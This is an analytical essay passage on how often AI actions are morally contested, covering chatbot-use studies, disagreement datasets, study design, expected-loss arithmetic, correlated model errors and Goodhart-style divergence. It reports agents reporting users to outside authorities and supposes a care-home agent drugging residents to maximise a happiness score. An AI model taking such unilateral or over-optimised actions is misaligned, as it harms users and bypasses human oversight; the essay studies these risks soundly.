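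Language models tend to favour reporting crimes when asked in the abstract. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) gave six models short descriptions of someone witnessing an assault, a burglary or a fraud. The descriptions varied in the seriousness of the crime and the witness's relationship to the culprit, from stranger to parent or child. When asked whether reporting the crime was right, every model had a median yes rate above 90%. The models predicted that people would report much less often, especially when the culprit was a friend or relative. When asked "Do you report it in that situation?", the models gave answers closer to their judgments of what was right than to their predictions of what people would do.

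None of these descriptions involved an AI reporting its own user, and answering yes to a question is very different from emailing the police. Kushal Agrawal and colleagues (2025) tested behaviour by giving models office tasks that exposed them to staged misconduct. The rate at which models reported it to outsiders varied widely between model families and rose substantially when the instructions told the agent to act morally.

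Whether to report wrongdoing was a hard case long before AI. When a duke praised a son for reporting that his father had stolen a sheep, Confucius replied that a son should not report his father. People have new reasons to disagree when an AI agent does the reporting. Some evaluators may object that nobody gave the agent an accountant's responsibilities. Others may fear what life would be like if every assistant could inform on its user. A law that gave agents an accountant's responsibilities would answer the first objection but strengthen the second.

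## How often AI actions are contested

Premise 4 is that most of the actions AI systems take are clear cases, but nobody appears to have directly measured what share are contested. Some researchers have counted what people ask chatbots to do in fairly natural samples of use, but they didn't ask a panel whether the chatbots' responses were acceptable. Others have collected many people's judgments, but about requests chosen for being difficult.

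### Steps, tasks, requests and policies

Any estimate of how often AI actions are contested depends on what counts as one action. Suppose a bookkeeping agent spends a month on a small firm's accounts, completing 40 tasks in 2,000 steps, such as opening a file or matching an invoice with a payment. During one task it finds signs of fraud and reports the owner to the authorities. If that report is the only contested action, the contested share is 1 in 2,000 steps (0.05%) or 1 in 40 tasks (2.5%). If only two of the tasks raised a moral question, the share among those two is 50%.

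Steps are a poor unit because their number depends on how engineers wrote the software. An agent that opens ten files with a single command takes fewer steps than one that opens them one at a time, so its contested share is higher even if both do the same work and make the same report. Tasks are a better unit because each matches something a person wanted done, but a longer task gives an agent more chances to do something contested. If each step has a 0.1% chance of being contested, independently of the others, a task of 10 steps has about a 1% chance of including a contested step, and a task of 500 steps has about a 39% chance (1 − 0.999^500). As people give agents longer tasks, the share of tasks with a contested step can rise while the share of contested steps stays the same.

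A company that runs a chatbot also sets general policies, such as how the chatbot should discuss abortion. The share of contested policies can differ greatly from the share of contested conversations. If a company has 50 policies and evaluators disagree about ten, a fifth of its policies are contested, even if those ten affect only one conversation in a thousand. If evaluators disagree only about a policy of praising users to keep their spirits up, and the chatbot does this every time, then every conversation is contested even though only one policy in 50 is contested.

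Premise 4 is about actions, so it is probably fairest to count by request for a chatbot and by task for an agent. A complaints panel will find its work much harder than either count suggests, because it sees only conversations that somebody objected to.

### What people use chatbots for

One of the largest studies of chatbot use seems to support premise 4. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) sorted conversations by topic and found that nearly 80% were about practical guidance, seeking information or writing. The study drew on more than 1.5 million messages that 130,000 users sent between May 2024 and July 2025, according to Entrepreneur's *Here’s How People Are Actually Using ChatGPT, According to OpenAI*. Practical guidance made up about 29%, and the other two about 24% each, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages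 Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. Tutoring alone made up roughly 10% of messages, and much of the writing was editing.

A conversation's topic only describes what it is about, while evaluators judge what the chatbot did in it. Editing a message is usually uncontroversial, but the message may be a letter dismissing an employee who has just become pregnant. Practical guidance can mean a marathon training plan or advice on whether to put a parent in a care home. So clear cases could make up less than 80% of conversations, and hard ones more than 20%.

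Sorting conversations by topic is especially likely to miss moral advice that emerges gradually. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real-world use of language models, describes long conversations, some with more than 200 exchanges, about spending, dating, gaming and careers. The AI told users what they "should" and "must" do, and users kept asking whether they were doing the right thing. A classifier might well label all of this as practical guidance. Some evaluators would welcome an assistant that bluntly tells a man to stop gambling, while others would want it to ask what he thinks a good life involves.

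### Requests that raise a moral question

In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) looked for moral questions in 10,000 opening requests in English from WildChat, a public archive of conversations with ChatGPT. They used a small language model to pick out requests for personal advice and to score how relevant each of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's 19 basic values was to the request. These values fall into four broad groups, and the researchers recorded a tension when a request centrally involved values from at least two groups. They found 92 requests for advice, of which 23 contained a tension.

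In *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026) searched the same archive for serious moral and existential questions that did not mention religion but to which a good answer probably would. They used simple rules to extract about 1.2 million question-like passages from 837,989 conversations. A language model then kept roughly 4,500 of them, and a second, stricter model kept about 1,100. Their final test included the question "Is it okay for friends to lie to each other?"

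| What the researchers counted | Number found | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice requests with a value tension | 23 | 10,000 opening requests | 0.23% |
| Advice requests with a value tension | 23 | 92 advice requests | 25% |
| Serious moral or existential questions | about 4,500 | about 1.2 million possible questions | about 0.4% |
| The same, after the stricter check | about 1,100 | about 1.2 million possible questions | about 0.1% |

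The first two rows describe the same 23 requests, so moral conflict in chatbot use can look rare or common depending on whether one quotes 0.23% or 25%. The lower figure is more relevant to premise 4, though with only 23 cases the true rate could plausibly be between about 0.15% and 0.35%.

However, neither team measured contested actions. A request can contain a tension and still get a response that nearly everyone accepts. In a scenario that Poole and Jahanbakhsh generated for their experiments, an artist has won a six-month residency but helps three elderly neighbours and a sister with newborn twins. An unmodified model told the artist to stay at home, while versions adapted to a user who cared a lot about achievement and independence recommended leaving. Evaluators might well disagree about either recommendation, but few would object to an answer that laid out both options and asked how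 easily someone else could take over. The 23 requests may therefore have led to fewer than 23 hard cases.

Other features of the two counts make them too low. Poole and Jahanbakhsh call their estimate conservative because it leaves out tensions that emerge later in a conversation or in requests that don't ask for advice, such as a student's request for an essay in favour of the death penalty. Wingate and colleagues told their model to be strict and to discard borderline questions, along with any that used religious language. They also used a version of the archive without toxic conversations, and those may well include many of the requests where people disagree about whether a chatbot should have refused.

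The archive also doesn't represent ordinary use well. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) cautions that WildChat does not represent ChatGPT users in general and that heavy users are prominent in it. Everyone in the archive agreed that their conversations might become public. Some shared very personal things anyway, but someone asking whether to confess an affair may prefer a service that doesn't publish the question. Because the archive consists of conversations, it can't show how often an agent with access to email or a bank account does something contested.

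### What the developers' evidence covers

In its 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic says it expects most of the model's everyday work, such as coding and writing, to involve no real conflict between being safe, ethical and helpful. The company sees far more of Claude's work than outsiders do, so its opinion deserves some weight, although it also has an interest in thinking its product uncontroversial. The statement is also limited to conflict among Anthropic's own priorities, and an answer about abortion can satisfy all of them and still divide readers.

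Anthropic researchers have also catalogued the values that Claude models express in real conversations. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) lists 3,307 of them, including "diplomatic cooperation" and "national sovereignty". The catalogue shows which values a model appeals to, but not how many people would accept what the model did. Two evaluators can agree that an answer expresses respect for national sovereignty but disagree about whether it should.

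For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI recruited about 1,000 members of the public in 19 countries to test its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Each participant read between 5 and 20 prompts and ranked four possible responses to each. A reasoning model then ranked the same responses by applying the Model Spec. On average, people agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. They disagreed mostly over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

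The 80% measures how often people agreed with a model, not how often they agreed with each other, so it doesn't give the share of clear cases. Suppose a case is clear only if at least 90% of people prefer the same response. If 80% of people agreed with the model on every comparison, then every comparison was contested. If everyone agreed with the model on four fifths of the comparisons and disagreed with it on the rest, then none were contested. Both possibilities give an average of 80%, and the truth is presumably somewhere between them.

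Like other forced choices, rankings also exaggerate disagreement about what is acceptable. More importantly for premise 4, OpenAI chose prompts for which the ideal behaviour might be subjective. Evaluators would have agreed much more about simple requests, such as converting miles into kilometres, but OpenAI would have learned very little from them.

### Requests chosen to be difficult

Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) searched for disagreement more systematically in *PLURIHARMS*. They took 5,692 prompts from an existing safety test and had a language model write eleven versions of each, from completely benign to unambiguously harmful. They selected 150 of the resulting 62,612 prompts, and a hundred people in the United States rated how harmful each one was, from 0 (asking about the weather in Seattle) to 100 (asking how to traffic children across borders).

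People disagreed most about prompts at levels 0.4 to 0.8 on the language model's scale of harm, which ran from 0 to 1. One of these was the question of which tools or objects appear most often in academic literature on self-harm. A nurse might ask this for a training course, but someone in danger might also ask it. People disagreed less about the most harmful prompts, as one would expect if those were clear cases of harm.

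The PluriHarms raters judged the prompts without seeing any responses. Someone who rates the question about self-harm at 30 and someone who rates it at 80 may both accept an answer that gives general findings and suggests where to get help. They may also disagree about a refusal. PluriHarms shows where to look for hard cases, but it can't show how a chatbot responded to the prompts or whether people accepted the response.

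In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) drew 150,000 random pairs of values from the catalogue by Huang and colleagues. They had language models write requests in which an assistant could not fully satisfy both values. In one, a manager who has to speak to the board in 30 minutes wants a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that a move to cloud computing will definitely halve IT costs. The researchers also wrote versions in which the user leaned heavily towards one of the two values. They then had models respond to the requests.

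Twelve models answered roughly 300,000 distinct requests, and another model scored how strongly each answer favoured each value, from 0 to 6. More than 220,000 of the requests produced a significant disagreement between at least two models, and over 70,000 divided most of the models.

Models can respond differently without their responses being contested, though. When a user asked how to build tools for self-defence in a dangerous situation, all the OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a gun from household items, but only some suggested other ways to stay safe. The answers differed a good deal in how helpful they were, yet they all passed a check against the Model Spec. An evaluator who wanted more advice might still find a refusal alone acceptable.

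The researchers ran this check with three models as graders. For 76.1% of a random sample of 1,000 requests, most of the graders found nothing wrong with any of the five OpenAI models' answers. This fell to 17.9% among requests where those models differed most. The first figure is encouraging for premise 4, because the requests were meant to force a conflict.

A majority vote hides disagreements among the graders. Of 5,000 answers, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% as problematic, o3 flagged 35.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 36.5%. Each pair of graders agreed on 68% to 77% of the answers, and chance-corrected agreement among all three was 0.42. Zhang and colleagues found that most of these disagreements came from different readings of the Model Spec rather than oversights.

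For example, a parent wanted a science curriculum for home schooling that avoided evolution and climate change, and the model supplied one. The o3 grader passed the answer because it contained no falsehoods. Claude 4 Sonnet judged that leaving out well-established theories was a failure of accuracy. More information about the curriculum would probably not settle the disagreement, and people could easily split the same way. The graders had a detailed written standard, which may have reduced their disagreement, but it allowed both readings.

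### What selection does to the figures

A dataset of difficult requests can't show how common such requests are in ordinary use (their base rate), because its makers chose how many to include. Li and colleagues aimed for 64% of the PluriHarms prompts to be at levels 0.4 to 0.6 and only 2% at the two extremes. This was sensible for studying disagreement, since requests that nearly everyone judges the same way, such as a question about the weather, would have taught them nothing about it.

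If half of the prompts at levels 0.4 to 0.8 divided people and none of the others did, about 40% of the prompts in PluriHarms would be contested, because those levels make up 79% of the intended mix. If only 1% of real requests fell at those levels, the contested share in real use would be 0.5%, about eighty times lower. Nobody knows what share of real requests fall there. Researchers could use that figure to reweight the results to match ordinary use, but without it the 40% is compatible with almost any contested share.

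Sometimes researchers select the sample after seeing the answers. Wingate and colleagues asked 1,125 Americans whether they would expect answers to 343 questions to mention religion. From these, they built their test out of the 150 questions where language models fell furthest short of people's expectations. They then reported that 27 models mentioned religion less than people expected in every category. The gap may be real, but its size in the test tells us little about ordinary questions. (If some evaluators object when an answer about grief leaves out prayer, it would also mean that answers most people find harmless are contested.)

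By contrast, Li and colleagues complain that safety datasets tend to contain too many obvious cases, such as requests for graphic violence alongside harmless ones. The MoralChoice researchers likewise dropped scenarios from their easy set when most annotators found them ambiguous. Evaluators tested on the remaining cases will agree very often, partly because the test leaves out the ambiguous ones.

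OpenAI's survey data are an example of this filtering. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published the criteria that participants had written or rated for 986 of the prompts. The full version keeps criteria that conflict. For a request about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was to leave out religious commentary unless the user asked for it, and another was to include the relevant Islamic context. The shorter "core" version has at most four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt, and includes neither of these. A reader who saw only the core version could easily conclude that the participants had agreed.

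Even the core criteria may be contested in other countries. In one case, a parent asked for help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay", and one core criterion was that the answer should affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. Judging by the Pew survey, most people in Ghana would reject this. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the core version often reflects the dominant views among the people they surveyed.

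Using language models as evaluators doesn't remove the problem. The Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics' *Trusting AI with Ethical Questions?* describes an experiment in which four models faced several kinds of trade-off. Their answers varied on everyday choices, such as a shorter commute or a higher salary. When two values that people hold sacred conflicted, such as worker safety and environmental protection, the models rated the choice as very difficult but almost always favoured human safety. These models are now out of date, but the result shows how a panel of models could make a hard case look clear. By contrast, the three graders of the Model Spec disagreed about many answers, so we can't correct for the use of models by adjusting every estimate in the same direction.

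### Designing the missing study

To measure how often AI actions are contested, researchers would have to draw actions at random from real use and show them to raters. The raters would need to see what the user wrote, what the AI did, and enough context to understand both. They would then say whether each action was acceptable, rather than pick a favourite from several responses. A fair sample of chatbot use would consist mostly of recipes, homework and emails, which raters would find boring. That is probably one reason researchers prefer difficult prompts.

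The raters should come from several countries and include people affected by the actions. For each action, the researchers would report the majority share overall and within each group. They would also have to choose a threshold for "nearly all" before seeing the results. An action on which 88% of raters agree is contested if the threshold is 90% but clear if it is 80%. Publishing the whole distribution of majority shares would let readers apply their own threshold.

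Small panels can easily misclassify actions. Suppose ten people rate each action, and an action counts as clear if at least nine give the same verdict. An action that splits the population 70 to 30 will count as clear about 15% of the time. With 50 raters and the same 90% threshold, this happens less than 0.1% of the time.

Mistaking clear actions for hard ones is a more serious problem when hard cases are rare. Suppose that 50 of 10,000 actions are truly hard, and that on each of the others a rater has a 2% chance of clicking the wrong button or taking an eccentric view. In a panel of ten, at least two people will do so on about 1.6% of the clear actions, so around 160 of them would look contested, more than three times the number of hard ones. Having a second panel of 50 people rate every action that the first panel split over would remove nearly all of these false alarms.

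The researchers would also have to separate hard cases from those left unresolved because facts are missing. Members of the second panel could say which facts would change their verdicts. The researchers could then supply those facts where they have them and count as hard only the cases that still divide the panel.

Contested cases could exist even if the study found none. If the share of contested actions is p, the probability that n randomly chosen actions include none is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because ln(0.05) is about −3. So if raters find no contested case in n actions, we can say with 95% confidence that the share is below about 3/n. This limit is 1% for 300 actions, 0.1% for 3,000, and 0.03% for 10,000.

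This limit assumes that the actions are independent and that the panel recognises every hard case. If the panel recognises only half of them, the limit doubles. If 10,000 requests come from 200 heavy users, the true limit is also higher than 0.03%, because one person's requests tend to resemble each other. The result applies only to the kind of use that the researchers sampled, so a null result for a bookkeeping agent would be very weak evidence about an agent that moderates political posts.

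Sampling likely contested requests separately from the rest can give a base rate with fewer ratings. Suppose a company has records of a million requests, and a classifier marks 1% of them as likely to divide people. Raters judge a random sample of the marked requests and find that 40% of the responses are contested. They also judge 3,000 random unmarked requests and find no contested responses. The marked requests then contribute about 0.4% to the overall share (1% × 40%), and the unmarked ones contribute at most about 0.1%, so the share is roughly between 0.4% and 0.5%. If the raters had judged only 300 unmarked requests, the upper limit would have been about 1.4%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the unmarked requests, which can look too trivial to check.

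In this design, unlike in PluriHarms, the researchers know what fraction of real use each group represents, so they can study many difficult requests and still work out how rare such requests are.

A single figure for how often raters agree can hide their disagreement about hard cases. Suppose two raters agree on 99% of clear actions and half of hard ones. If 1% of the actions are hard, they agree on 98.5% overall, and if none are hard, they agree on 99%. Both figures look excellent, although in the first case the raters agree on hard actions no more often than they would by tossing coins. A company could bring the first figure even closer to 99% by logging every file its agent opens as a separate action. The raters would agree about these extra actions without being any better at judging the hard ones.

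Privacy may be the main obstacle to such a study. Companies hold the records of what their chatbots do, but most users would not want strangers in several countries to read their conversations about private matters such as their marriages. Researchers can ask for permission, as WildChat did, but the people who agree may be those whose conversations are less private. A business that uses agents for its own accounts or deliveries has an easier task, because it could remove names and pay people to judge a random sample of the agents' work.

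## Why a small share of hard cases can matter

Suppose researchers ran such a study and found that 0.5% of an AI system's actions are contested. Premise 4 would then be true, since the other 99.5% would be clear cases. But this percentage weights every action equally, and some actions have much larger consequences than others. If the bookkeeping agent reports an innocent user for fraud and the report ruins his firm, that one step matters more than the other 1,999 combined.

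Hard cases can be rare and still account for most of the harm that depends on how well cases are judged. But if people mostly disagree about small things, such as whether to joke in a letter to a client, hard cases can be rare and also account for little of that harm.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) suggests that a small share of AI agents' actions may carry much of the risk. The company sampled 998,481 tool calls, which are single actions such as running a program or sending a message, by agents that its customers had built on its Claude models. Claude classified the calls. Most were low-risk, and only 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. The riskier groups included retrieving patients' medical records and moving containers of metallic sodium in a laboratory. Anthropic suspects that many of the riskiest actions were only tests, but it warns that a single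 error among the real ones could have significant consequences. People were involved in some way in 87% of the tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% of those on highly complex ones.

These figures show that an average over a million actions can look reassuring while most of the danger lies in a few thousand of them. They don't measure how often people contest actions. Sending an email to a customer is irreversible, for example, but hardly anyone objects to most such emails.

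### Calculating the loss

To compare the two kinds of case, we can estimate how much harm bad verdicts would do in each:

expected loss = sum over all types of case of (number of actions × chance of a bad verdict × stake)

The stake is the average harm a bad verdict causes, whether it allows a harmful action or blocks a good one. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Type of case | Actions | Chance of a bad verdict | Stake | Expected loss |
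|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 995,000 | 0.1% | 1 | 995 |
| Contested, high stakes | 5,000 | 30% | 20 | 30,000 |
| Contested, low stakes | 5,000 | 10% | 1 | 500 |

If the 5,000 contested actions have high stakes, the total loss is 30,995, and contested actions cause about 97% of it. If they have low stakes and evaluators judge them better, the total is 1,495, and the contested actions still cause about a third of it, though they are only half a percent of all actions.

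With this mix there are 199 clear actions for every contested one. Contested actions therefore cause most of the loss only if the expected loss from each is more than 199 times that from a clear one. This ratio is 6,000 in the high-stakes example and 100 in the low-stakes example.

To choose between the two examples, we would have to know the average stakes and the error rates. A company could estimate the stakes from complaints, compensation claims and the cost of undoing mistakes. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* lists factors that such an estimate should include, such as how severe and reversible a harm is and how many people it affects. Contested actions do not always have the higher stakes. For example, nearly everyone would condemn an agent for wiping a hospital's records. If one of the 995 bad verdicts on clear actions allowed that to happen, at a stake of 30,000, clear cases would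 account for about half of the loss in the high-stakes example.

The error rate is harder to estimate, because hard cases have no agreed correct answers. We could count objections instead of errors. If contested actions split people 70 to 30 and the system always sides with the majority, 30% of people object each time, and the loss is again 5,000 × 0.3 × 20 = 30,000. Improving the system's judgment could not reduce this loss. But we would also have to count objections to clear actions. If 3% of people objected to a typical clear action, the loss from those actions would be 995,000 × 0.03 × 1 = 29,850, almost as much as from the contested ones. Which cases matter most can therefore depend on what we count as a loss.

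### One model, one mistake

The calculation doesn't show how mistakes are distributed. Suppose 5,000 children each tell a different school counsellor that they have been skipping meals and ask the counsellor not to tell their parents. If each counsellor independently has a 30% chance of deciding badly, about 1,500 children will get a bad decision, almost certainly between 1,400 and 1,600. If the children all tell the same tutoring program instead, and it makes the same decision for all of them, there is a 30% chance that all 5,000 get a bad decision and a 70% chance that none do.

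The expected number of bad decisions is 1,500 either way, so the expected loss is the same if losses simply add up, but it can differ if they don't. A girl whose counsellor handles her case badly can talk to another, who may well decide differently, but if the program handles it badly, a second conversation with the program will probably go the same way. Counsellors who decide differently can also compare results and learn which approach works better.

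In 2021, Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan formalised this concern as "algorithmic monoculture". According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), they showed that a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than noisy, independent evaluators would. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which every institution uses the same model, errors are perfectly correlated, and having many decision-makers brings no benefit.

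A shared model also has advantages. It treats similar children alike, and its developer can correct a mistake everywhere at once. But somebody has to recognise the mistake first, which is hard when people disagree about whether it is a mistake.

Using models from several companies helps less than one might hope. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. (Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so people would probably beat the random figure too.)

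Kim and colleagues also simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for a job. If 20 firms chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm instead ranked applicants with a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If all the firms had used the same model and ranking, 75% would have got none. Some of the excluded applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, so not all of the exclusions were mistakes.

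The evidence on moral verdicts, as opposed to multiple-choice questions and job applications, is mixed. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in Moral Machine dilemmas, larger models on the whole lean the same way as people, but their preferences are nearly deterministic while people's are more graded. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, ten values made up 81.6% of the values that models mentioned in their reasons but only 35.2% of those that people mentioned. A panel of different models matched the distribution of human verdicts better than any single model did, but on the most divisive dilemmas its share of "acceptable" verdicts still differed from the human share by about 30 percentage points on average.

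*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from different companies gave systematically different weights to moral concerns such as care and loyalty. That is some reason to expect their mistakes to differ too. But most of the models differed from the average American in the same way, giving more weight to the concerns that liberals stress and less to those that conservatives stress.

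### Outlooks that agree until the extremes

The discussion so far assumes that the share of contested cases is fixed, but it could change as a system's work changes. An argument by the blogger Scott Alexander suggests that people who agree about nearly everything today might disagree badly about future cases.

*The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (Alexander, 2018) describes how the ranking of the happiest countries depends on the survey question. Scandinavian countries come first when people rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries when people report how much positive emotion they feel, and African countries when people report how meaningful their lives are. Yet everyone agrees that a rich man with a loving family is happier than a prisoner in chronic pain. Alexander thinks people learn the word "happy" from cases like these, in which all the ingredients of happiness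 are present or absent together. Two people can therefore learn slightly different concepts without noticing, because they give the same answer to almost every question. They discover the difference only when they compare cases that have different ingredients, such as Finland and Costa Rica.

Alexander thinks morality works the same way. Utilitarians, religious believers and people who think morality consists of rules all approve of giving to charity and condemn stealing from the poor. But if each group got everything it wanted, the results would have little in common. A utilitarian who cared only about pleasure might fill the universe with drugged rats, while a believer might want everyone to spend their lives singing hymns. Alexander compares the outlooks to railway lines in the San Francisco area that share a track through several stations and then end on opposite sides of the map. Passengers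 who stay on the shared stretch don't need to know which line they are on.

So even if evaluators agree about 99.9% of an agent's present actions, we can't conclude that they would agree about very different ones.

### A model of two evaluators

How much people lose when their outlooks diverge depends on how they diverge. Alexander took the idea that "the tails come apart" from Gregory Lewis's *Why the tails come apart* (2014), which explains why the tallest basketball players are rarely the best. Height helps, but so do agility and coordination, and someone extreme in one respect is usually closer to average in the others.

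Suppose two evaluators, Ann and Ben, each score many options. Their scores follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between them is ρ. If Ann gives an option a score of a, Ben's expected score for it is ρ × a. (Lewis calls this multiplier R-square, but it is the correlation, not its square.) Ann ranks her favourite first partly for qualities that Ben also values and partly for ones that he doesn't, so he gets only some of the benefit.

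Suppose ρ is 0.9 and there are 1,000 options. The best of 1,000 random scores averages about 3.24, so Ann can expect that score from her favourite. Ben's expected score for it is 0.9 × 3.24 = 2.92. His own favourite would average 3.24, so he loses about 0.32, or 10%, by letting Ann choose. A random option would average 0 for him, and he will almost never find Ann's favourite worse than average.

Searching through more options makes little difference to this. With a million options, Ann can expect about 4.86 and Ben about 4.38. The gap has grown from 0.32 to 0.49, but Ben is much better off than when Ann chose from only 1,000. If moral outlooks were like this, their divergence at the extremes would be a minor problem.

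Alexander himself doubts that they are. In the model, Ben always likes Ann's ideal slightly less than his own. But a religious believer would find a universe of drugged rats "completely abominable", in Alexander's words, rather than second-best. This is why Alexander turned to the railway map.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, worked out what makes the difference. Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They treat a measure as the true goal plus a discrepancy and ask what happens to the goal when someone selects the options that score highest on the measure. Here Ben's score can stand for the goal and Ann's for the measure.

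If the discrepancies follow a bell curve, very large ones are so rare that the measure remains useful even under strong selection. If they are heavy-tailed, meaning usually small but occasionally enormous, the options that measure highest are mostly ones with enormous discrepancies. Beyond some point, stricter selection can then make things worse for Ben. For such cases, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest selecting at least a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of the options, where ρ is the correlation. For ρ = 0.9 this is about 48%, so Ann shouldn't narrow her choice beyond roughly the top half. To pick safely from the top 1%, she would need a correlation of 0.99995.

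The worst results come when the discrepancy depends on the goal, so that the options Ann overrates most are also the ones Ben finds most terrible. Ben's expected score can then fall without limit as Ann selects more strictly. This is close to what Alexander describes. A follow-up by Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, suggests that dependence between the goal and the discrepancy doesn't change the nature of the result when neither has heavy tails.

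Nobody has measured which kind of discrepancy moral disagreement involves. This is hard to learn from surveys of ordinary cases, because the two kinds look much alike except at the extremes.

### Would AI go to the extremes?

Alexander was thinking of a distant future in which people can do almost anything. His argument applies to AI systems only if they move beyond the situations where moral outlooks agree. This could happen if they search harder for the best option or gain powers that nobody had before.

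A care home might ask its AI agent to make the residents happier. If the agent can only order food and arrange visits, its best plan might be fresh bread and a weekly concert, and few people would object. If it also controls the medication, it might find a dose that keeps everyone dazed but content. An evaluator who cares only about how the residents feel could consider this the best plan, while others would find it outrageous.

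The danger in this example comes from combining a search for the highest-scoring plan with control of the medication. An agent that could only order food might compare a million menus and still only choose a meal. An agent that controlled the medication might also do no harm if it chose the first sensible plan instead of the one with the highest score. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that the danger applies to general-purpose AI as a whole, because any objective developers train a system on is at best a proxy for what they want. It is probably right about the proxy, but how much harm follows still depends on the tails of the discrepancy between the two and on how strongly the system optimises, and both will differ between systems.

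There is little sign so far of a shift toward risky and highly autonomous uses of AI agents. Software engineering made up nearly half of the tool calls Anthropic sampled. But the company expects such uses to become more common as agents spread to other industries. In its constitution, Anthropic also hopes that many copies of Claude working on their own might compress decades of scientific progress into a few years. If they did, people would have to judge actions for which they have no settled rules.

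New technology can make some hard cases less common. One reader of Alexander's essay pointed out that a technique for correcting genetic defects might lead fewer people to choose abortion, which is bitterly disputed. Other inventions have had the opposite effect. The disagreement over creating people, for example, mattered less when nobody could easily create people or prevent their creation.

### Keeping to ordinary tasks

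Another reader replied to Alexander that moral rules work only in the kind of world that produced them, so people should avoid extreme situations instead of trying to work out what to do in them. For AI, this would mean limiting systems' powers and giving them only familiar tasks. The care home's agent, for example, would order the bread but have no role in medication.

Limiting AI to ordinary tasks would mean giving up whatever less ordinary systems might achieve. Anthropic's constitution mentions defeating diseases that have plagued people for thousands of years, and it says that being unhelpful is never automatically safe. Someone would also have to decide which tasks are ordinary, and a task can stop being ordinary when enough people use the same system for it. The constitution warns that a model talking to so many people at once could affect society far more than one person who pushed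 the same views.

A milder version would let systems do unfamiliar work but stop them from optimising so hard. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rule for heavy tails does this, but it sacrifices much of the benefit if the tails turn out not to be heavy. In the example of Ann and Ben, picking at random from the better 48% of options would give Ann about 0.82 on average instead of 3.24, and Ben about 0.74 instead of 2.92. Both would lose about three quarters of the benefit to avoid a danger that doesn't exist in the bell-curve model.

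### Choosing what every outlook can accept

A third reader suggested giving a system several moral outlooks. Developers would scale the outlooks' scores so that they roughly agree on ordinary cases, and the system would choose the option whose lowest score is highest. The example below shows how this might work in the care home, using invented scores from evaluators who care most about pleasure, personal choice or family duty.

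| Plan | Pleasure | Choice | Family duty | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Better food and music | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| More visits from relatives | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Permanent drugged contentment | 100 | −30 | −30 | −30 |

An agent that chose the plan with the highest average score would drug the residents, because one score of 100 outweighs two of −30, while an agent that followed the cautious rule would arrange more visits. As long as changing nothing is an option, the cautious rule never picks a plan that is worse than the present by any outlook's scores.

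When outlooks differ only as Ann's and Ben's do, people lose very little by compromising. If Ann and Ben chose the option with the highest average of their two scores, each could expect about 3.16. That is only 0.08 less than Ann could expect if she chose alone, and more than Ben could expect if she chose for him.

The rule becomes costly when one outlook rejects almost everything. Suppose a fourth evaluator thinks that no program should have any say in the care of old people and scores every change at −1. The agent must now change nothing, even if the other three would all welcome the visits. Leaving this evaluator out would solve the problem, but then somebody has to decide whose outlook counts, and people disagree about that too. (The agent could pass the choice to the home's manager, provided it recognised that the choice was hard.)

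The scaling is also less reliable than it seems. Evaluators can compare their scores for food and music because they have all judged such things before, but those scores don't show how bad −30 is, or whether the evaluator who gave it was exaggerating to get a veto. The guarantee also depends on the present situation being acceptable. If the home is so short of staff that residents lie in wet beds all night, changing nothing still scores 0, but only because the developers chose the present as the zero point.

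## Recognising hard cases and handing them to people

The care home's agent could leave the decision about medication to the manager. Premise 5 makes this a general policy, where an AI acts alone on clear cases and defers on hard ones. If the policy works, the AI never decides hard cases, so it hardly matters how much harm its mistakes on them would do. But the AI has to recognise a hard case before it acts, whereas an evaluator can wait to see whether anyone objects.

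### Options on a par

Ruth Chang proposes a version of this policy in *Human in the Loop!*. She accepts that machines will go on making choices for people, and wants developers to design them to recognise hard choices and bring a person in. She calls a choice hard when the options are what she terms "on a par", meaning that neither is better than the other but they are not equal. People can still compare such options, and usually each is better in some respects, as when someone is choosing between becoming a doctor and becoming an architect.

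*Oxford professor Ruth Chang discusses AI and human values* (The Dartmouth, 2024) reports that Chang told an audience that current AI always ranks one option as better than, worse than or equal to another. She would add a fourth output, in which the system leaves the decision to a person. A New Statesman column (2021) attributes the problem to treating values like lengths or weights, although no common unit measures both the joy of holding a newborn and the pleasure of playing with a puppy.

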